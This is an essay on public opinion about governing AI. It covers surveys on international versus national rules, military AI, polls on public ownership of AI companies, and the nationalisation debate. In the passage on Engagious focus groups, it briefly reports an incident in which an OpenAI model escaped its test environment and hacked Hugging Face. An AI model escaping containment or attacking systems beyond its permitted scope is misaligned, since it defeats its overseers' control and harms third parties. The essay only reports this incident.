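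### Why the two AI leaders differ from the rest

Rivalry might explain the Chinese and American results. People who see AI as a contest may not want rules that the other side helps to write. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, while 76% did not. This explanation would fit RAND's finding, and it would mean that an AI race pushes the public in the competing countries towards national control.

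Distrust of China can't be enough to turn people against international rules, though. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, most people in nearly every European country distrusted China's ability to regulate AI. Yet Germans and Britons in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred international rules. So did Indians, although Indian and Chinese soldiers have fought on their shared border in recent years. If rivalry is the explanation, it has to be rivalry over the lead in AI rather than general hostility.

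A country's lead in AI could produce the same answers even if its people felt no hostility towards rival countries. International rules would give the rest of the world a say over American and Chinese companies, so Brazilians would gain influence and Americans would lose it. Lundgren and Tallberg lean towards this kind of explanation, comparing their result with research on trade and the environment in which people's views followed their country's competitive position.

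Trust in one's own government is a weaker explanation. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of the 25 countries, as did about two-thirds or more of Germans and South Africans. All three publics preferred international rules in the experiment, while Americans, 44% of whom trusted their own country on AI, had no preference. The Pew survey didn't cover China, so trust might still explain the Chinese result. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people with more confidence in their government favoured government over firms more strongly, which may help explain why that preference was strongest in China.

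Attitudes to national sovereignty seem a more plausible explanation for the United States. Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that reduced its sovereignty. Those who disagreed had essentially no preference for international AI rules, while those who agreed had a sizeable one. Brazilians and Indians tended to agree, and Americans' answers were more evenly spread. Americans may therefore treat AI rules as they treat other international commitments.

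A much larger survey, on the bolder idea of a world government, supports that for Americans but not for Chinese people. Between 2017 and 2021, Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli asked more than 42,000 people about a democratic world government that would deal with problems such as climate change, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*. Democracy Without Borders describes the United States as the one exception to broad support, and Oxford's politics department (DPIR) lists China among the supportive countries. If Chinese people welcome a world government in general but want national rules for AI, something about AI must explain the difference, perhaps the rivalry, China's strong position or the government's familiar role in controlling technology. The comparison is loose, since a world government dealing with climate change would not have threatened an industry in which China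 leads.

Data from seven countries can't settle which explanation is right. If the ranking were random, the two AI leaders, the United States and China, would be the least keen on international rules one time in 21, because there are 21 ways to pick two countries out of seven. This makes the ranking suggestive, but the two countries also share huge economies, large armies and a long history of refusing to let other countries bind them, and each of these would predict the same ranking. With only two such countries, a statistical model can't separate the effects of these features.

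Comparing individuals cannot separate the explanations either, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask how threatened people felt by a rival. An experiment could help separate them by varying which countries take part in the international rules. Some Americans could read about rules agreed with Britain and Japan, and others about rules agreed with Britain, Japan and China. People who object to sharing power with a rival should dislike only the version with China, while people who want to protect American sovereignty or an American lead should dislike both.

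*Who supports digital sovereignty regarding artificial intelligence?* (König and Leidorf-Tidå) describes a survey asking people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden whether they would back home-grown AI even if it cost more and worked worse. The researchers planned to test separately whether nationalism, attachment to Europe, support for state intervention, and trust in American and Chinese companies explained their answers. This would help to distinguish dislike of foreign firms from a general liking for the state.

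Polling in Europe gives some sign of how people react when leaders warn them about falling behind. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European leaders called for less regulation and more investment to keep up with other nations. But YouGov found that between 55% and 73% of people in seven EU countries put effective regulation first, while 11% to 20% put free development first (Euronews, 2025). Euronews also reports that EU citizens tended to think the bloc was as competitive in AI as American companies. People who don't believe they are behind have little reason to give up rules to catch up, so the poll can't show how they would react if the warnings convinced them.

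### Warfare and the preference for international rules

Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for international over national rules was strongest for AI in warfare. International rules had an advantage of 5.0 points for warfare, 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. If rivalry pushed people towards national rules, the preference for international ones should have been weakest for warfare, because rivalry should matter most where countries might use AI against each other.

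People seem to want shared limits on the uses of AI that could hurt them most, like the long-standing limits on chemical and nuclear weapons. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that one country's choices most obviously affect others in warfare. Missiles can cross borders, for example, whereas a badly designed police camera in Manchester mostly harms people there.

The result is stronger evidence against rivalry as a general explanation than against its role in the two countries racing for the lead, because the other five of the seven publics dominate the average. On the warfare questions, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, as the rivalry explanation predicts. Americans again had no clear preference, which neither fits the explanation well nor refutes it. Rivalry might cancel out a wish for arms control among Americans, or they might be indifferent.

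The wording may also have increased the advantage for international rules. The text on warfare mentioned some people's worries about arms races and compliance with "international laws of war", which suggests an international remedy. The texts on policing and the workplace raised concerns such as privacy, bias and lost jobs, none of them obviously international. A text that described the danger as falling behind an enemy might have produced a smaller advantage for international rules, or none.

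### Military AI in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues came closer to measuring threat. Between late January and early March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to destroying enemy units with a defence system that acts without human intervention.

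The researchers compared three explanations for how people rated military AI. People might judge it as they judge AI in general, so that someone who finds chatbots useful also trusts the army with AI. They might reject it because they think machines should never decide who lives and dies. Or they might judge it as they judge armies, in which case hawkish people, who accept military force more readily, would support it more. The researchers also asked whether people thought the international order works and whether China, Russia and the United States behave responsibly. These questions are the survey's only indirect measure of perceived threat, and the researchers did not ask people directly how threatened they felt.

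The table gives the change in support, on the seven-point scale, for each extra point of agreement, holding the other answers constant.

| Belief | What the researchers expected | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | More support | +0.45 |
| Countries sometimes need military force | More support | +0.17 |
| Machines must never decide over life and death | Less support | -0.01 |
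| The international order works | Less support | +0.10 |
| The major powers behave responsibly | Less support | -0.02 |
| AI is dangerous | Less support | +0.10 |

Views of AI in general are by far the best predictor of support for military AI. Someone who gives AI's benefits the highest rating would rate its military uses about 2.7 points higher than someone who gives the lowest. The equivalent difference is about 1 point for hawkishness and about 0.1 for trust in the major powers. People who doubted that the international order works were also less supportive of military AI, although a sense of danger should have made them more supportive.

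The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular of the six uses in every country, and people with strong moral objections to killing by machine supported it less. Those objections did not extend to the uses involving satellite images or evacuation routes.

Part of the result for AI's benefits is close to common sense. Jungherr and colleagues measured views of those benefits partly by asking whether AI would help governments to plan and to manage crises, and someone who thinks so will probably think it can help an army. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would push up the figures for AI's benefits, its dangers and the international order, and could hide some of the effect of moral objections. This tendency is less likely to explain why views of AI's benefits mattered so much more than views of its dangers, since people answered both on the same scale.

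Threat had a small role in the countries closer to Russia. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI. Support differed by only about 0.3 of a point between people with the lowest and highest trust in Russia, but few people in those countries trust Russia much, which makes any link harder to detect. In the United States and the United Kingdom, people who trusted the United States more were slightly more supportive, which seems to reflect confidence in an ally or in their own army more than fear.

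Trust in China was not reliably linked to support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. Americans' answers on China varied widely, so a lack of variation probably doesn't explain the missing link there. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, had high average support, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.6 in Britain. But people in Taiwan were also more optimistic about AI, which would account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.7-point difference. Support was also high in China, which faces no such claim on its own territory.

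Differences between the nine countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. A contest between governments is a feature of countries, so on this evidence it can explain only a small part of why some people accept military AI and others do not. However, neither survey was designed to change how threatened its respondents felt, and Jungherr and colleagues asked whether military uses were appropriate, not who should control them.

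## Races between companies and the demand for public control

Most people have no side in a race between companies, so theories about threat from a rival group apply only if people see the public as their own group and the companies together as the rival. Senator Bernie Sanders encourages this view in a June 2026 press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which sets the American people against "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

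A race between companies could also raise demand for public control without any hostility. Suppose three firms would each like to test a new model for another six months, but each expects the other two to release theirs immediately. All three then release early, though they might all prefer a rule that made everyone wait. Someone who sees the race this way would want a regulator with power over every firm, but would have no particular reason to want a tougher president or state ownership.

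### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that describes a race between AI companies to a random half of participants and then asks everyone about regulation or public ownership. Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether governments or firms would write the rules, but did not describe the firms as racing.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is the closest registered trial. It randomly assigns participants to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. They then divide $100 among four organisations and rate policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The trial could show whether thinking about their economic position changes what people want done about AI, but it covers neither an AI race nor who should control AI. With 200 to 267 people in each group,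 it could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or larger. That is more than the effect of imagining war on people's stated wish for a dominant leader.

A direct test would have to separate the effect of racing from that of ordinary carelessness about safety. One group could read that a company skipped safety tests because a competitor was about to release a model, another that it skipped them to save money, and a third only that it released the model. If the first two groups wanted equally strict rules, the cause would be the skipped tests, not the race. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence consists of polls on public control that hardly mention races.

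### Half the stock of the AI companies

The most widely reported figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 American adults. Half of them, chosen at random, read that "a Senator" had recently put forward a bill under which AI companies would have to hand over half of their shares to a fund that belongs to the American people. The other half read the same text with Bernie Sanders named as the senator. Everyone then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

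| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | Bernie Sanders named (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Total support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it. Press reports such as TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* give the sample behind the 69% as 1,690, but only 849 people answered that version. After allowing for the weighting, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points about one time in twenty, so the evidence that the name affected overall support is borderline. The name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59% without it and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

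The survey's design probably pushed support up. Respondents could not answer "don't know", and some of the 48% who "somewhat" supported the stock transfer were probably unsure. When Verasight asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and offered "not sure", 35% chose it. The survey also asked about AI-made weapons, cyberattacks and job losses before it asked about the stock transfer. The question just before that one was whether AI companies had made respondents' own finances better or worse.

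The question also mentioned no costs. According to TNW, critics argue that a forced transfer would violate property rights, discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Respondents weren't offered an alternative policy either, which can matter a great deal. In the AI Policy Institute poll of the same month, respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The 69% result shows that Americans don't recoil from public ownership, but not that they prefer it to a tax or a regulator.

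### A share of the profits or a say in the product

The stock question also left out the fund's voting power and dividend, so some respondents may have pictured payments to the public and others a power to block company decisions. Under the bill, as Sanders's office describes it, a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would also pay a dividend, which at 5% a year on an estimated $7 trillion could give every American more than $1,000. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes Sanders as saying that the government would have equal representation on company boards.

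Wanting a share of the money from AI is different from wanting control over it. Alaska has saved surplus oil revenue in a public fund since 1976 and is paying each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*), but the payment doesn't give residents a vote on where companies drill. A regulator can stop a company from releasing a product without owning any of its shares. Only the regulator's power, or voting shares like those in Sanders's bill, would centralise decisions about the most capable AI.

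A claim on profits may even reduce public demand for control. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership would entangle the companies' profits and valuations with the public interest. If a voter's dividend depended on OpenAI's earnings, she would lose money when a safety review delayed its next model and gain if it beat Google. Owning part of the companies could therefore make the public more eager for them to race.

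When the same Verasight survey asked more directly about control, 81% said they would let the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", with Democrats and Republicans only three points apart. Asked more generally who should have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure. Support for the government was again similar among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%). The 49% is the better guide to how many people want government authority, because the first question assumes the system is risky, which is what the two sides disagree about in a real dispute.

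Rivalry with China doesn't seem to be the main reason people want more control of AI. In the survey, 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China, the lowest share for any of the six possible worries about AI. Between 43% and 51% were very concerned about each of the other five, including job loss and AI that people can no longer shut down. These are averages, so they can't show whether the people who worried most about China were also the ones who wanted more control.

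### Urgent rules and the fear of Big Tech

In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 78% said it was "extremely" or "very" urgent for the government to "address artificial intelligence regulation". The question didn't specify more regulation or less, so voters who want licences for AI models and voters who want Congress to stop California from regulating them could both have called it urgent. The other two answers were "not very" and "not at all" urgent, so people with mild concern had to overstate or understate it.

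Balara, reporting the poll for Fox, wrote that voters wanted the federal government to act, but the question's wording was just "the government", which could include a state government. Voters also didn't want the federal government to do the job alone. When asked who should have "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI, 54% said the tech industry, 51% the federal government and 39% state governments. Respondents rated each one separately, so one person could choose all three.

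A month later, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. The earlier question used the words "a greater potential threat to the country's future", according to the Washington Free Beacon.

The 5-point lead in 2026 is within the margin of error, since a poll of this size needs a lead of about 6 points to rule out a tie. The change since 2019 is much too large to be chance, though the polling method may have contributed to it. Fox polled only by telephone until 2024, and now some voters answer online. The share who said they didn't know fell from 7% in 2019 to about 1% in 2026. Even if that whole drop had gone to Big Tech, its share would still have risen by about 11 points for other reasons.

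AI may be one reason voters fear Big Tech. Chris Anderson, one of Fox's pollsters, thinks that as AI spreads, voters are asking whether companies outside public control have become too powerful. But the question was about Big Tech, which also includes social media and online shopping, and about fear, not remedies. A voter who fears Google's power might want a state-run rival, or might want the government to break Google into five companies, which would disperse decisions about AI. Nearly half of voters also still feared the government more than Big Tech, and the government is the body that would take control.

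### Jobs, children and distrust

CBS News (2026) found in May that 65% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 41% of workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI, and 65% of all adults said the government had done too little to regulate it. Worry about work can't explain all of the demand for regulation, because only 32% of employed Republicans were worried about this, yet 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

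Fear for jobs also seems to make people want economic help at least as much as control of AI. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), Verasight let 1,000 adults choose any number of seven policies in early June. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend (39.9%), followed by free retraining (37.3%) and easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%). A ban on AI got 17.7%. The list steered people towards economic help, because the ban was the only option that would control what companies build.

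Message tests compare motives more directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly AI could improve, and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. The team supports campaigning for AI rules and wanted to learn which messages work, so it had no obvious reason to favour one theme. However, several of its members work in campaigning and may judge success by what gets people to act.

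The main argument that a race between companies is dangerous is that firms will cut corners and lose control of their systems, which is close to the theme that moved people least. A story about racing firms might work better if it ended with a chatbot harming a teenager or with a wave of layoffs, but then people might be persuaded by the harm rather than the race. The test also measured potential to mobilise, and a mobilised person could demand a regulator, a dividend or a ban.

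The ranking may already be out of date. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people registered their reactions to a script as they listened. In July 2026 the script cited the heads of AI companies to support its warnings about catastrophe, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August it instead cited a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Participants now found the danger plausible, and many were horrified. The firm also changed other parts of the script and didn't assign people to versions at random, so the stronger reaction can't be credited to the incident alone. The July participants supported specific rules, such as safety testing, whether or not they feared catastrophe.

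Many people distrust AI companies. In a Verasight poll, 43% of respondents thought the companies proposed regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they did it mainly to protect the public. It is less clear whether this distrust causes the demand for rules. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, after adjusting for other attitudes, people who saw AI as riskier were reliably more supportive of regulating it, but people who trusted technology firms less were not. Distrust may have more effect on who people want to write the rules than on whether they want rules.

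### The debate on nationalising AI companies

Nationalisation became a serious subject in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over the company's refusal to let the government use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes this as a dispute over who decides which uses are acceptable. A military customer can argue that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful uses, and that argument gets stronger as the military depends more on the model.

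Most of the public sided with the company's right to set limits. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, commissioned by the think tank. In the poll, 53% would let companies restrict how their technology is used, and 29% would require them to give the military full access. The question named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might ban, which probably increased support for the companies. Using emergency laws to force companies to comply was opposed by 45% and favoured by 35%, but 54% of Republicans were in favour. More than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

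Four months later, in the Verasight survey, far more people gave the final say on safety to the government than to the companies. Both results make sense if people care less about who holds the power than about whether someone can say no. In February the company was trying to stop the government from doing something, while the June question suggested a government stopping a company. Different wording could also explain the change. But if people do support whichever side is trying to stop the other, a poll showing support for government control in one dispute is weak evidence of support for it in the next.

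According to an article in the Cairo Review, the United States will probably avoid outright takeovers and continue with "soft nationalisation", in which companies stay private but the government gets early access to their models, influence over releases and priority in a crisis. The article lists four events that could push Washington further: a breakthrough by China, a model with dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, and military dependence on the companies. Only the first requires a foreign rival, though rivalry would make military dependence more likely. The article also warns that pulling American companies closer to the state could lead Beijing to do the same with Chinese companies.

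The case for full public ownership rests mostly on concern about corporate power. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that both companies began with promises to develop AI for humanity and gave in to market incentives. They propose that if investors abandon the companies, the government should turn their research into something like the national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. They also use the race between companies as an argument for central control, because they think public ownership would end the wasteful duplication of ever-larger training runs. They mention China only as a source of free models that could help put the American companies out of business.

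In June, Trump also said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already been pitching the idea to officials in private. That week, Trump had signed an order that asked companies to submit advanced models for government review but didn't require it. A government can evidently want a share of the companies' gains while leaving product decisions to them. Lichtenberg points out that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so a stake might amount to a bailout.

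David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, responded to Senator Sanders's plan by warning that nationalisation would fuse corporate and government power. He argued that America would not really have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Because Sacks presents China as both a rival and an example to avoid, anyone persuaded by him would see the rivalry as a reason to oppose central control.

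Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, expects job losses to lead to nationalisation. He told other company heads that supporters of nationalisation had momentum, and that a firm boasting that AI had let it dismiss two-thirds of its staff "might as well just go sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto". Karp has a business interest in warning against nationalisation, but his view is consistent with the message tests, in which job losses were among the themes that moved people most.
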